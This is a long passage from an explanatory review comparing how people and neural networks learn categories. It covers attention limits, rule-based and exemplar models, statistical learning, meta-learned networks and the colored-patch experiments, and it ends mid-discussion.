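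Galdo and colleagues asked which limits on attention best explain human learning. They started with a model that adjusts attention by gradient descent to make correct answers more likely, then added several kinds of limits. One kind penalizes dividing attention. For example, suppose the square roots of the attention strengths must add up to 1. A single feature that gets all the attention has a strength of 1, but two features that share it equally have strengths of ¼ each, for a total of ½. Under the usual rule that the strengths themselves add up to 1, the total is the same either way.

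The researchers fitted their models to answers and eye movements from four well-known category-learning experiments, and to answers alone from a fifth. They consistently found evidence that people attend to as few features as possible, and that features inhibit one another as they compete for attention. The models combine these limits with gradient descent, so the results support a human preference for few features but don't show that people reach it by testing rules.

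### Rules with exceptions

RULEX, which Nosofsky, Palmeri and Stephen McKinley published in 1994, does test rules. It first looks for a single feature that sorts every example correctly. If it finds none, it tries single features that sort most of them correctly and rules that combine features. It then stores the exceptions to its rule, often with only some of their features.

In type I, the first step is enough. In type II, no single feature predicts the category better than chance, so RULEX needs a rule with two features. In type IV, the rule "black objects belong here" is right for six of the eight objects, and the learner must also remember that the small black square doesn't belong and the large white triangle does. In type VI, no rule with one or two features is useful, so the learner has to memorize the objects.

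Each learner picks the first rule to try at random, so people who see the same examples can end up with different rules. If half of a group sorts by color and half by shape, the group's average answers look like those of people who weigh both features equally. The generalized context model and RULEX can therefore both fit average results well while describing very different individuals. Psychologists have to look at each person's pattern of answers to tell the two models apart.

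### What happens when there are more features

Most of these experiments used three to five features, far fewer than everyday objects have. Vong, Hendrickson and colleagues varied the number in *Do Additional Features Help or Hurt Category Learning?* They asked 886 people to each sort 100 drawings of amoebas into two categories, and told them the correct answer after each drawing. Each amoeba had 4, 10 or 16 features, all of them legs that came in two versions.

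In every condition, one feature indicated the right category 90% of the time. The other features were useless in the "single" condition, but each indicated the right category 70% of the time in the "intermediate" condition and 90% of the time in the "all" condition. The features were independent of each other within a category, so an ideal learner would gain from every additional useful one.

Going from 4 to 16 features lowered people's accuracy by about 15 percentage points in the single condition and 11 points in the intermediate condition, but made no clear difference in the all condition. In the intermediate condition, people did worse even though each new feature carried information.

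Because accuracy in the "all" condition may have been too high to improve, Vong and colleagues ran a second experiment with 888 people. All the features were equally predictive, at 70%, 80% or 90%, and the number of features again had no effect. When each feature was right 70% of the time, people averaged only 63% correct in the last 20 trials. Someone who knew which category each version of a leg indicated, and went with the majority, would be right 78% of the time with 4 legs and 95% with 16. People therefore had room to improve but did not use the extra information.

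The researchers compared people with three models:

- The optimal model learned how strongly every feature indicated each category and combined all the evidence.
- The rule model followed a rule about one feature and replaced it after an error, favoring rules that had worked before.
- The limited model also used one feature at a time, but kept a running estimate of how often each value of that feature occurred in each category.

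The optimal model's accuracy typically differed from people's by 14 to 25 percentage points, depending on the condition. The other two models' accuracy differed from people's by 5 points or less.

Useless features hurt the limited model because they make it less likely to pick a good one. The model gives each feature a score of (1 + correct predictions)/(2 + trials) and picks each with probability proportional to its score. A feature that was right on 9 of 10 trials scores 0.83, while a useless or untried one scores about 0.5. The model therefore picks the good feature 36% of the time when there are three useless ones, but only 10% of the time when there are 15. When all the features are equally good, it doesn't matter which one the model picks, so adding more neither helps nor hurts.

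When Vong and colleagues compared the models with individuals, the limited model fitted most people best in most conditions. In the hardest conditions, many people's results looked like random guessing. The comparison used only each person's accuracy in blocks of 20 trials, so it didn't identify which features they relied on. The results are good evidence that people use few features at once, but much weaker evidence about whether they represent those features as rules. The limited model attends to few features, as a hypothesis tester would, but it keeps graded estimates, as a statistical learner would.

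### Learning without looking for a rule

People also learn regularities when they aren't looking for any. In the 1960s, Arthur Reber asked people to memorize strings of letters that followed an artificial grammar, a set of rules about which letters could come after which. He then told them about the existence of the rules and asked them to judge whether new strings followed them. They did well above chance, but could not explain the grammar. Reber called this implicit learning. Critics replied that participants may have remembered common pairs and triples of letters. This knowledge is conscious and is enough to judge many new strings, but participants wouldn't mention it if the experimenter asked only about the grammar.

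Infants can learn patterns in speech, though they can hardly be testing rules that they could state. In 1996, Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport played eight-month-olds two minutes of continuous speech made of invented words. Within a word, the same syllable always followed each syllable, but several different syllables could follow the end of a word. The infants later listened to the words and to sequences that crossed word boundaries for different lengths of time, so they had learned which syllables went together.

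Peck, Lu and Rissman (2026), in *Spontaneous emergence of context-dependent statistical learning in humans and neural networks*, showed that adults can learn statistical patterns even when they conflict. Participants saw 1,600 pictures of objects, one after another, and reported whether each contained a "+" or a "×". Unknown to them, the pictures came in pairs, and the sequence switched between two contexts every 50 pairs, which changed most of the pairings. The same object might therefore predict different objects in the two contexts. Fifty people were given no sign of the switches, and another fifty saw a border whose color showed which context applied.

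Afterwards, participants saw six objects from one context, then another object, and chose which object should follow it. Both groups chose correctly more often than chance, even when the wrong option would have been correct in the other context. The colored border made little or no difference. Most participants showed no explicit awareness that the pictures came in pairs.

Reaction times suggest more modest learning. People who can predict the second object of a pair should respond to it faster than to the first. In the group without borders, people at first responded more slowly to the second object in a changing pair, perhaps because the old pairing interfered. They responded equally fast to both objects only by the last quarter of the task.

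Peck and colleagues also trained recurrent networks, which carry information from one item in a sequence to the next. They trained the networks to predict the next object, using as many objects as people had seen. Networks with moderately varied starting weights learned both sets of pairs without any information about the context, and their results were closest to the human results. Information about the context was spread across many hidden units. People and networks can both learn conflicting regularities by exposure, but their similar behavior doesn't show that they represent the context in the same way.

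### Cues that are only sometimes right

Gluck and Bower's study of medical diagnosis provided some of the best evidence that people can learn categories much as the delta rule does. Participants diagnosed patients with one of two invented diseases. The common disease was three times as frequent as the rare one, and none of the four symptoms was a sure sign of either. If a symptom's presence is coded as 1 and its absence as 0, and the target is +1 for the rare disease and −1 for the common one, the delta rule settles near the weights in the last column:

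| Symptom | Present in rare disease | Present in common disease | Patients with the symptom who have the rare disease | Delta-rule weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 20% | 50% | 0.43 |
| 2 | 40% | 30% | 31% | −0.04 |
| 3 | 30% | 40% | 20% | −0.31 |
| 4 | 20% | 60% | 10% | −0.77 |

Half of the patients with symptom 1 had the rare disease, so the symptom alone favored neither disease. But participants judged that a patient with symptom 1 was more likely to have the rare disease. The delta rule produces the same error. The other symptoms mostly push the score towards the common disease, so symptom 1 needs a positive weight to offset them when they occur together in patients with the rare disease. A person who counted how often each symptom occurred with each disease would not make this error.

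The mistake may partly be a misunderstanding. If participants took "has symptom 1" to mean "has only symptom 1", the correct probability of the rare disease is 67%, and they were right to favor it.

Barbara Knowlton, Larry Squire and Gluck later used a similar task, in which people predicted the weather from cards that were reliable only some of the time. Patients with amnesia initially improved about as fast as healthy people, although they had trouble remembering the training. This suggested that people could learn probabilities without conscious memory. But in 2002, Gluck and other colleagues found that many healthy participants began with simple strategies, such as learning only what each card meant when it appeared alone. Accuracy can therefore improve gradually even when people are using a series of simple strategies, just as it can when they find solutions suddenly.

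### Children attend more broadly

Young children attend less selectively than adults. Daniel Plebanek and Vladimir Sloutsky (2017) showed adults and children aged four and five a pair of overlapping shapes and told them to attend to one. Adults noticed more changes in that shape than children did, but children noticed more changes in the other shape than adults did. In a second task, children remembered irrelevant features better than adults did.

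People therefore don't prefer to use few features at every age. Children learn many everyday categories while their attention is still broad, and features that are irrelevant to one task may be useful in the next. But children who take in many features don't necessarily combine them as a model trained by gradient descent would. These tasks measured what children noticed and remembered, which could include far more features than they would use to sort objects.

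### One learning system or several

Some psychologists explain the mixed evidence by proposing separate learning systems. In the COVIS model, which Gregory Ashby and colleagues published in 1998, people use one system to consciously test rules they can put into words. A second system gradually learns to connect what a person sees with a response, and handles categories that no simple rule describes. Matsuka and Corter contrast this with single-system models such as ALCOVE, which use the same attention weights and memories for both kinds of category.

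Researchers who argue that people have two learning systems, one that consciously tests rules and one that learns implicitly, look for conditions that affect one and not the other. Elliott Waldron and Ashby gave people a second task to do while they learned categories. The second task slowed the learning of a simple rule about one feature much more than the learning of a complex category that depended on three features. This makes sense if the second task occupies working memory that conscious rule testing needs and the implicit system does not.

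Nosofsky and Kruschke replied that ALCOVE could produce the same result if the second task interfered with learning what to attend to. Learning a rule about one feature requires narrow attention, which helps less when three features matter. The disagreement is therefore about whether there are two learning systems, not only whether the two kinds of learning differ in difficulty or brain activity. One system with two parts, attention and memory, can look like two systems when an experiment disrupts only one part.

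The dispute also affects comparisons with networks. If people have a separate rule system, gradient descent might resemble only part of human learning. If people have a single system, the main differences between people and networks would be how narrowly they focus attention and which features they start with. Researchers have found many differences between the two kinds of category, but each side has explained most of the other's results.

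### Limits as a source of human biases

Thomas Griffiths, a cognitive scientist, argued in *Understanding Human Intelligence Through Human Limitations* (2020) that people think as they do because of the limits they work under. They have only a short lifetime to gather examples, so they need strong inductive biases to learn from few of them. Because each person has only one brain to process those examples, people benefit from methods that save effort, such as breaking a problem into smaller ones. They can pass on what they know only through slow channels such as speech, which makes language and teaching valuable.

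Engineers can relax all three limits for a machine by training it on more text than anyone could read, adding processors, and copying its weights into another machine. Griffiths therefore sees little reason to expect machines to solve tasks the way people do just because they become good at them.

A preference for few features fits this argument well. When most features are irrelevant, a learner that uses all of them may need thousands of examples. A person in an experiment with 100 trials doesn't see that many, and does better to rely on a few features if only a few matter.

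However, the argument doesn't establish which limit produced a particular habit. Participants in the amoeba experiments could look for as long as they liked, and rewarding faster answers did not change their accuracy, so a lack of time to see the legs is an unlikely explanation. Vong and colleagues suggest that memory may have restricted what people could learn. They also suggest that, even without a capacity limit, people may have learned from experience that a few good features are usually enough. The features of everyday objects often carry overlapping information, so a second or third feature adds less than it did in the experiment.

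## Category learning in people and networks compared

If people learn by narrowing their attention, a category that depends on one feature should be easier for them than one that depends on two, even when the objects are the same. There is no obvious reason to expect this difference in a network that adjusts all its weights at once. Psychologists test this with two tasks called filtration and condensation.

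### One relevant feature or two

In a filtration task, one feature decides the category and the learner can ignore the others. In a condensation task, the learner has to combine two features. In 1993, John Kruschke compared people and networks on both tasks, using eight rectangles with a line inside each. There were four rectangle heights and four line positions, and the eight combinations used formed a ring when height was plotted against position. For filtration, a boundary parallel to one axis divided the ring into two categories, so only one feature mattered. For condensation, the boundary was diagonal, so the learner needed both features.

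People and ALCOVE, the network with an attention strength for each feature, learned the filtration task faster. But Hanson, Caglar and Hanson (2018) recount in *Attentional Bias in Human Category Learning* that a standard backpropagation network with one hidden layer learned both tasks equally fast.

A calculation with a single logistic unit helps to explain the network's result. Number the heights and positions from 1 to 4. The eight rectangles are those with exactly one extreme value, such as position 1 with height 2, or position 3 with height 4. Give the unit one input for each position and one for each height, and set an input to 1 if the rectangle has that value and to 0 if it doesn't. For filtration, category A contains positions 1 and 2. For condensation, it contains the rectangles whose two numbers add up to less than 5. After one step from zero, the weights are proportional to the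 average of the label times each input:

| Input | Filtration | Condensation |
|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Position 2 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Position 3 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Position 4 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Height 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Heights 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Height 4 | 0 | −0.25 |

Each rectangle activates one position input and one height input. In both tasks, the weights of these two inputs add up to 0.25 for every rectangle in category A and −0.25 for every other rectangle. The two tasks also stay equal at every later step, so using a second feature does not slow this learner down.

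Hanson and colleagues used the same rectangles but gave the network a second hidden layer, with only three units. This network learned filtration faster than condensation, although it had no built-in attention mechanism. It learned very slowly, and the researchers trained it for 2,000 trials, compared with 50 for the network with one hidden layer. Both networks learned by backpropagation, so Kruschke's result depended on the network's design and doesn't hold for gradient descent in general. But the experiment doesn't show that depth made the difference, because the new layer also limited the network's capacity by forcing all the information through three units.

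A second experiment used two families of ten computer-generated faces, each family consisting of random variations on one prototype. Each category was a single family in the filtration condition and a mix of both families in the condensation condition. Sixteen students learned the filtration categories and fifteen learned the condensation categories, over 200 trials. Both the students and the networks, including one with a single hidden layer, learned the filtration categories faster. Hanson and colleagues conclude that even an ordinary network shows a human-like attentional bias if the objects are complex enough.

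The faces don't support that conclusion well, because the two conditions also differed in how far apart the categories lay. The researchers used other students' similarity ratings to place each face in a five-dimensional space. In the filtration condition, the positions of faces correlated at 0.89 within a category and 0.32 between categories, a gap of 0.57. In the condensation condition, the correlations were 0.65 and 0.42, a gap of 0.23. Any learner that judges faces by their overall similarity would find the filtration categories easier, with or without selective attention. The rectangles make a fairer test because they are the same in both tasks and only the category boundary moves.

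### Cue conflict, zero shot and partial exposure

In *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022) designed a protocol to measure how any system that learns categories treats new objects, which learning speed doesn't show. They call generalization rule-based if it uses the fewest features that separate the categories, and exemplar-based if it relies on similarity to the training examples across many features.

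In their illustration, green objects are "daxes", purple objects are "feps", and shape is irrelevant. The learner sees one of three sets of training objects and then has to classify a green circle:

| Condition | Daxes in training | Feps in training | Rule-based answer | Exemplar-based answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | Green diamond | Purple circle | Depends on the feature chosen | No preference |
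| Zero shot | Green diamond | Purple diamond | Dax | Dax |
| Partial exposure | Green diamond | Purple diamond, purple circle | Dax | No clear preference |

In the cue-conflict condition, color and shape predict the category equally well, so the answer shows which feature the learner prefers. In the zero-shot condition, the learner has never seen a circle, so only color can guide its answer. Partial exposure adds a purple circle, which is a fep. A rule-based learner takes feps of two shapes as further evidence that shape doesn't matter. An exemplar-based learner becomes less likely to call the green circle a dax, because the purple circle is a fep of the same shape.

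Dasgupta and colleagues turn the answers into two measures, counting an answer as correct if it follows color:

feature-level bias = accuracy in cue conflict − 50%

exemplar bias = accuracy in zero shot − accuracy in partial exposure.

The second measure, exemplar bias, shows how many features a learner uses, but not whether it represents a rule. The generalized context model stores every example, yet its exemplar bias depends on how it divides its attention between features. In this example, each difference counts as 1, c is 2, and the green diamond appears twice in partial exposure so that both categories are equally common. With equal attention to color and shape, the model classifies the green circle as a dax 73% of the time after zero shot and 59% after partial exposure, an exemplar bias of 14 points. With all its attention on color, it does so 88% of the time in both conditions, so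 its exemplar bias is zero.

Dasgupta and colleagues first tried the protocol on points in a plane, where the horizontal and vertical positions played the parts of color and shape. Neither direction was easier to learn than the other. They compared three kinds of learner:

- Linear logistic regression had no exemplar bias. When the researchers gave it the product of the two features as an extra input, a bias appeared. A penalty on squared weights reduced this bias, and an L1 penalty removed it.
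- A Gaussian process, which predicts the label of a new point from its similarity to the training points, had a large bias. The bias grew when the researchers made similarity fall off faster with distance.
- Neural networks lay in between. Increasing the hidden layer from two units to 16 raised the bias, but a larger network with four hidden layers showed no further increase.

A learner can have a bias near zero and still use the irrelevant feature. After one training step from zero weights in partial exposure, a linear unit gives that feature half as much weight as the relevant one, but still classifies about 91% of the test points correctly.

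A small recurrent network judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, with the presence of the word "film" as the irrelevant feature. Its accuracy was 84% when it had never seen the word in training, but fell to 30% after partial exposure, when the word had appeared only in reviews of one category. The network also had a strong feature-level bias, following the sentiment 20% of the time and the word "film" 80% of the time in the cue-conflict condition.

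The researchers then trained convolutional networks on photographs of celebrities, using six pairs of attributes such as "male" and "high cheekbones". The exemplar bias varied with how easy each attribute was to learn, but the overall trend still implied a bias when both attributes in a pair were equally easy. Discarding data could therefore improve a network. In one test, networks were trained to recognize men using photographs that included no blond men. They classified 60% of blond men correctly when the training photographs included blond women, and 75% when the researchers left those women out.

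Partial exposure links the irrelevant feature to the label with a correlation of 0.58, which may explain the drop in accuracy. Dasgupta and colleagues argue against this explanation because the drop disappeared when they trained networks on other mixtures of photographs with the same correlation. However, any other mixture with that correlation and equally common categories has to include some examples of the combination used as the test. In the mixture they used for photographs, a quarter of one category had that combination, so the networks could learn about it directly and would be expected to do better. The control is therefore weaker evidence against the correlation explanation than it seems.

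The protocol can isolate the effect of a network's design, because different networks can learn from identical data. It is less informative about people, because the paper reports no new human data and relies on earlier research for its claim that people usually answer "dax" after partial exposure. People also have years of experience with colors and shapes, while the networks had only their training examples.

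### Rules and the statistics they leave behind

A learner can do well on data produced by a rule without learning the rule, because the rule also creates statistical patterns. In *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning*, Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) used a game to try to separate learning the rule from learning those patterns. The player sees a grid of 49 tiles, all covered except one red tile. The aim is to uncover all the other red tiles while uncovering as few blue ones as possible. The pattern of red tiles follows one of eight rules, such as being symmetrical, forming a rectangle, or containing two copies of a shape.

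For each rule, the researchers also made boards with similar statistics that didn't come from the rule. They trained a network to predict the color of a hidden tile from the other 48. They then took a random board and recolored its tiles one at a time according to the network's predictions, going through the whole board 20 times. They call the resulting boards metamers, after colors that look the same but are different mixtures of light. The metamers mostly matched the original boards in the number of red tiles and in how often neighboring tiles had the same color, with exceptions for two of the rules.

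Each of 800 people played boards from one rule or one set of metamers. The researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards good choices, to train separate networks on each kind of board. They scored each player by comparing the number of blue tiles uncovered with the number uncovered by a simple strategy of clicking next to known red tiles.

People did better on the boards that followed rules than on the metamers, while networks on average did better on the metamers. However, people did no better on symmetrical boards than on their metamers, and networks did better on rectangles and crosses than on their metamers. Three other network designs, including a transformer, also did better on metamers overall. People beat networks on the boards for seven of the eight rules, but did worse than networks on seven of the eight sets of metamers. When Kumar and colleagues pooled all the metamers,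 the networks' advantage over people was too small to rule out chance.

The researchers also looked at individual choices. On one half-finished symmetrical board, the network tended to click a tile that symmetry guaranteed to be blue, while most people clicked one that had to be red. Individual choices are more direct evidence about the rule than a total score, but these come from a few selected boards and ten people for each rule.

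The experiment doesn't show why people had the advantage. Each network trained for at least two million games on boards of the same kind as the new test boards, whereas people had only brief instructions and what they already knew. Most adults have seen many rectangles and symmetrical shapes, so their experience may explain their preference for rules just as well as a difference in how they learn would. The metamers may also favor networks, because a network generated them. They contain the regularities that a network could learn and may leave out those it couldn't.

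### Giving a network prior experience

Meta-learning gives a network relevant experience before the experiment. Researchers train the network on thousands of small learning tasks, adjusting it according to how well it learns each one, and then test how it learns a new task. If this network generalizes as people do and an otherwise identical network without this experience doesn't, the difference must come from the experience.

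Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths (2024), in *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks*, trained a network on 10,000 concepts defined by logical formulas, most of them short, such as "green or triangular". For each concept, the network took a few steps of gradient descent on some labeled objects. An outer procedure then adjusted the network's starting weights so that these steps would produce better predictions. After this training, the network still learned new concepts by ordinary gradient descent, but it started from the adjusted weights.

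In one classic experiment, people learned to classify nine objects, each with four features, and then classified those objects and seven new ones. The prior-trained network's answers accounted for 95% of the variation in people's answers. The network also learned Shepard and colleagues' six types of category in much the same order of difficulty as people, although in some settings type II was harder for it than type III. With suitable starting weights, gradient descent can therefore produce human-like generalization from a few examples.

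The comparison with a standard network is less informative, because that network gave all 16 objects the same 52% probability of belonging to the first category, so it had learned nothing useful from the nine examples. We can't tell how it would have generalized after more training. The prior-trained network also did poorly where it had little training. In another experiment, the category depended on whether two features had the same value, a rule that takes a long formula to express. When every feature of a new object was 0, people put it in the first category 66% of the time, while the prior-trained network did so only 14% of the time.

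Marinescu and colleagues chose logical formulas because a model based on them already fitted human learning, so they in effect supplied the human bias by hand. A network called ERMI, short for "ecologically rational meta-learned inference", is instead trained on tasks meant to resemble those in everyday life. Jagadish, Coda-Forno and colleagues had the language model Claude 2 write these tasks for *Human-like Category Learning by Injecting Ecological Priors from Large Language Models* (2024). Claude 2 first proposed features and categories, such as sodium, fat and protein for telling healthy foods from unhealthy ones. It then listed foods with a label and a numerical value for each feature. The researchers collected about 11,500 tasks with three features and similar numbers with four and six.

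They compared the statistics of these tasks and 28 real datasets. In both collections, a simple linear classifier was only about 75% accurate, features were often correlated, and a few features tended to matter more than the rest. Artificial tasks with random linear boundaries were more predictable and had uncorrelated features.

ERMI is a small transformer that receives the objects and labels one after another and predicts the label of the next object. During meta-training, gradient descent adjusts its weights to improve these predictions. The researchers then freeze the weights, so ERMI learns the experimental categories in context. They trained an identical transformer on the artificial linear tasks. The next table gives the average error of each learner on the six types over 15 blocks of trials:

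| Type | People | ERMI | Same network, linear tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 2.0% | 5.9% | 6.9% |
| II | 5.7% | 8.9% | 40.9% |
| III | 10.2% | 8.6% | 24.0% |
| IV | 11.2% | 8.3% | 14.3% |
| V | 12.1% | 8.9% | 28.8% |
| VI | 20.5% | 11.7% | 42.0% |

The network trained on linear tasks failed at type II, where neither relevant feature predicts the category on its own. ERMI learned all six types, with type I the easiest and type VI the hardest, as they are for people. The two networks differed only in their training tasks, so changing those tasks alone can make a network's errors much more like people's.

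But ERMI doesn't reproduce the best-known part of the human result, the advantage of type II over types III to V. It made slightly more errors on type II than on the other three. Jagadish and colleagues point out the same departure from the human order when they test Claude 2 directly. In that test, which had six blocks, the three learners made the following errors:

| Learner | Type II | Type III | Type IV |
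|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.7% | 21.6% | 23.1% |
| ERMI | 13.7% | 13.2% | 12.5% |
| Claude 2 | 5.2% | 4.0% | 3.7% |

ERMI's error rates were closer to people's than Claude 2's were, mainly because Claude 2 learned much faster than people. ERMI also predicted people's individual choices better. These results apply to one language model from 2023, which had to work from written descriptions of the objects and always gave its most probable answer.

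The researchers also compared how well ERMI and established psychological models fitted the choices of 96 adults. They estimated that ERMI was the best model for 43% of people and that an older Bayesian model, which groups similar objects into clusters, was best for 41%. Before the researchers applied a penalty for adjustable parameters, the generalized context model fitted the choices more closely than ERMI did, but it has several such parameters for each person and ERMI has one. ERMI's advantage is therefore that it predicts people's choices well with little adjustment.

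In a second experiment, people sorted nonsense words into two groups, each of which contained one word that looked more like the other group. Early on, people's answers fitted a model that compares each word with the typical member of each group. After about five blocks, a model that stores individual words fitted better. ERMI's answers changed in the same way by the second block. In a third experiment, ERMI's judgments of new objects were closer to people's than were those of the network trained on linear tasks. ERMI developed this pattern in two blocks, while people needed at least 16. Jagadish and colleagues suggest that limiting the network's computing resources might close part of the gap.

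ERMI's training tasks came from Claude 2, which makes it harder to say what kind of experience was responsible for its behavior. Claude 2 learned from text written by people, so its tasks may reflect how people describe the world as well as how the world is, and some human biases could have entered the training data. The comparison with real datasets reduces this concern but can't remove it, because it checked only a few statistical properties.

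### Training a network on people's answers

In *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026) aimed to predict human judgments as accurately as possible. They started with Bayesian models, which represent explicit hypotheses. Such a model gives every candidate rule a probability, lowers the probability of rules that fit the examples badly, and classifies new cases by combining the rules' predictions, weighted by probability. The researchers trained a transformer on artificial tasks drawn from the Bayesian model until its predictions were similar to that model's, then trained it further on people's answers.

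One of the four domains was a game in which people see a few numbers produced by a hidden program and judge which others it might produce. After the first stage, the transformer's predictions correlated at 0.997 with those of a Bayesian model with 5,084 hypotheses. The network computed its answers in one pass, without listing hypotheses or calculating a probability for each. A learner can thus behave almost exactly as if it were weighing explicit hypotheses without being programmed to represent any, so its answers alone are weak evidence about whether it has them.

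The second stage improved the predictions further. The researchers measured accuracy by log-likelihood, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities a model gave to people's actual answers. Values closer to zero are better. On new answers about Shepard-type categories, the hybrid model scored −5,261 and the Bayesian model −5,554. A network trained only on human answers scored −5,925, so the artificial tasks helped considerably.

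In the number game, most of the hybrid model's improvement over the Bayesian model came from learning about people's answers, and a smaller part came from the network's greater flexibility. The Bayesian model scored −31,333 and the hybrid −28,158. When the researchers adjusted all the probabilities in the Bayesian model to fit people's answers, its score rose to −28,737, about four fifths of the way to the hybrid's. Before that adjustment, the Bayesian model could favor a rule that most people missed or found unconvincing, such as multiples of 6 when given 66 and 78.

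Since the hybrid model learns from human answers, its accuracy doesn't show that people and networks learn alike. Lake and colleagues say the model's two stages aren't meant to describe how people acquire biases. The model is more useful for finding regularities in human judgment that existing theories leave out.

### Similarities in the course of learning

People and networks can resemble each other early in learning, before either has learned the categories. In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024), Rubruck, Bauer, Saxe and Summerfield trained both on a task with hierarchical categories. At first, the networks' outputs matched how common each label was, regardless of the object shown. People who learned the task over three days showed signs of the same phase.

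The formula for the first step shows how this can happen in a network with a bias weight, which acts like a weight on an input that is always 1. If 80% of examples have the label +1, the average of the label times this input is 0.6, compared with 0.2 for each weak cue in the earlier example with 102 cues. The network can therefore learn that one answer is common before it learns much about the objects. People could behave the same way by deliberately guessing the most common answer, so the resemblance doesn't show that people and networks share a mechanism.

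In *Comparing supervised learning dynamics* (2024), Huber, Mast and Wichmann trained people and image networks on the same limited set of images with the same feedback, and repeatedly tested them on new images. The networks needed about as much data as people did, contrary to the common view that they always need far more. But people's accuracy on new images rose along with their accuracy on the training images, while the networks' accuracy on new images lagged behind. The networks seem to have first learned details specific to the training images. Differences in images or feedback can't explain the lag, since both were matched, but the experiment couldn't equalize what people had already learned about objects.

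Children have had less time to gather such experience. In *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, Qiu and Leong (2026) compared 24 children aged five to seven with a convolutional network. Each child learned six invented categories, such as "modis", which depended on size, shape or surface pattern. For each category, the child saw six pairs of objects for six seconds each. The experimenter named the category for one, three or all six pairs, and for the others said only "Look at these!" The child then picked out the modis from 12 new objects.

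The pairs also differed in how easy they were to compare. In high-alignment pairs, two objects from different categories differed only in the relevant feature. In low-alignment pairs, they differed in other ways too. The average scores were:

| Relevant feature and alignment | Children, one labeled pair | Children, six labeled pairs | Network, one labeled pair | Network, six labeled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
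| Size, high | 69% | 100% | 91% | 90% |
| Size, low | 56% | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| Shape, high | 100% | 96% | 53% | 80% |
| Shape, low | 79% | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Pattern, high | 100% | 100% | 68% | 90% |
| Pattern, low | 81% | 82% | 72% | 93% |

The children and the network could both sometimes do well with a single labeled pair, but their results depended heavily on the feature that defined the category. Children did best with shape and worst with size, and the reverse was true for the network. Poor alignment lowered children's scores by about 20 points overall, but it hurt them least when the category depended on shape. More labels helped the network on average but didn't reliably help the children.

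Qiu and Leong tried to give both learners the same conditions, but some differences remained. Only the network received a signal for every unlabeled pair indicating whether the two objects belonged to the same category. It also went through its training images 200 times. The scoring differed somewhat too. The children's score counted how many of the six category members they found, so wrongly choosing other objects didn't lower it, while the network's score covered every image in the test.

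The opposite preferences are still too large for scoring alone to explain, at least for shape with high alignment and one labeled pair, where the children found every member and the network was close to chance. The cause is not yet known. Five-year-olds already know many words for objects that differ mainly in shape, so the children's preference may come from experience as well as from how they see or learn. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary the learner's earlier experience, which they can do with a network but not with a child.

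## Predictive features that machines use and people miss

Malhotra and colleagues found a larger gap between adults and networks than Qiu and Leong found between children and a network. In some of the adults' tasks, every training image contained a visible feature that indicated the right category, but the adults learned nothing from it.

### Objects made of colored patches

Each object consisted of 30 to 55 colored patches on a white background. The patches formed five straight segments, and the arrangement of the segments gave the object its overall shape. Each of the five categories had its own shape and also a second feature, which depended on the task:

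- In the patch task, a patch of a certain color always appeared at a certain place in the picture.
- In the segment task, one of the five segments always had a certain color.
- In the size task, the patches had a certain average size.
- In the color task, the whole object had a certain color.

Twenty-five people learned each task over 300 training trials. Some test images kept the two features together, others combined the shape of one category with the second feature of another, and the rest contained only one feature. Someone who has learned only shape has to guess when shape is missing, which gives 20% correct.

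The researchers compared people with a ResNet-50 already trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and with an ideal statistical learner. The ideal learner counts how often each value of each feature occurs in each category, adds one to every count to avoid zero probabilities, and combines the features with Bayes' rule. Suppose it is trained on 60 objects from each category in the color task, and a new object has the shape of category A and the color of category B. Category A gets a weight of 61 × 1, B gets 1 × 61, and the other three categories get 1 × 1 each. A and B each have a probability of 61/125, or 49%. From the shape alone, the learner would give A a probability of 61/65, or 94%.

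When both features were present in every training image, the ideal learner used both, but people and the network each relied mainly on one. In the patch, segment and size tasks, people relied on shape and were right only 20 to 24% of the time with the second feature alone. The network did well with the second feature alone, and when the features conflicted, it followed shape no more often than chance. It had learned something about shape in these three tasks, but much less than the ideal learner. The network's reliance on the second feature resembles the simplicity bias of networks that ignored photographs joined to digits.

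The researchers then scattered the segments in a fifth of the training images, which removed the shape from those images but kept the second feature. The network now relied almost exclusively on the second feature. In the patch, segment and size tasks, people kept using shape. When they had only the second feature, they were right 18 to 24% of the time, statistically no better than guessing.

Shape was a less complete guide in this version. Someone who used only shape had to guess on about 60 of the 300 training images and would get about 48 of those guesses wrong. But no training image paired one category's shape with another category's label, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would stick with shape if it pointed to wrong answers.

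In the color task, people's average results looked like the ideal learner's. But when both features were fully predictive, the average combined two groups, 12 people who relied mainly on shape and 13 who relied mainly on color. When shape was missing from a fifth of the images, 7 people relied on shape and 18 on color. People may have adapted to the more predictive feature, but a shift of this size could be due to chance in groups of 25.

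Nobody switched from one feature to the other during training in any of the tasks. Malhotra and colleagues conclude that people stayed with a feature as long as it gave them enough right answers, rather than systematically exploring the features and choosing the best.

### Learning without a shape

People might have missed the second feature only because shape was easier to learn. To find out, the researchers scattered the segments in every training image, which left the second feature as the only guide. They trained ten people on each feature for 500 trials, with the following results on new images:

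| Predictive feature | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Overall color | 98.7% |
| Average patch size | 52.4% |
| Color of one segment | 21.5% |
| Location of one patch | 17.5% |

The network learned all four features. People learned overall color quickly and partly learned patch size, but they did no better than guessing on segment color and patch location.

The patches were large enough to see. In a pilot study, people looked at a highlighted patch and then, after a blank screen, clicked on the patch at the same position in another image. The median click was a quarter of a patch width from the patch's center.

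In a further experiment, the researchers told people which feature to look for, highlighted it in two examples, showed each image for three seconds instead of one, and offered a larger bonus. Accuracy was still at chance for patch location and segment color. With only ten people per feature, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement, but most people clearly did not solve the tasks.

### Limited capacity or lifelong experience

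Malhotra and colleagues explain these failures mainly by people's limited capacity. In the segment task, a person could remember all five colors of an object and rule out any missing from the next object in the same category. Doing this for five categories at once would strain or exceed visual memory. Networks, by contrast, can learn arbitrary labels for a set of random static images as large as ImageNet's set of photographs.

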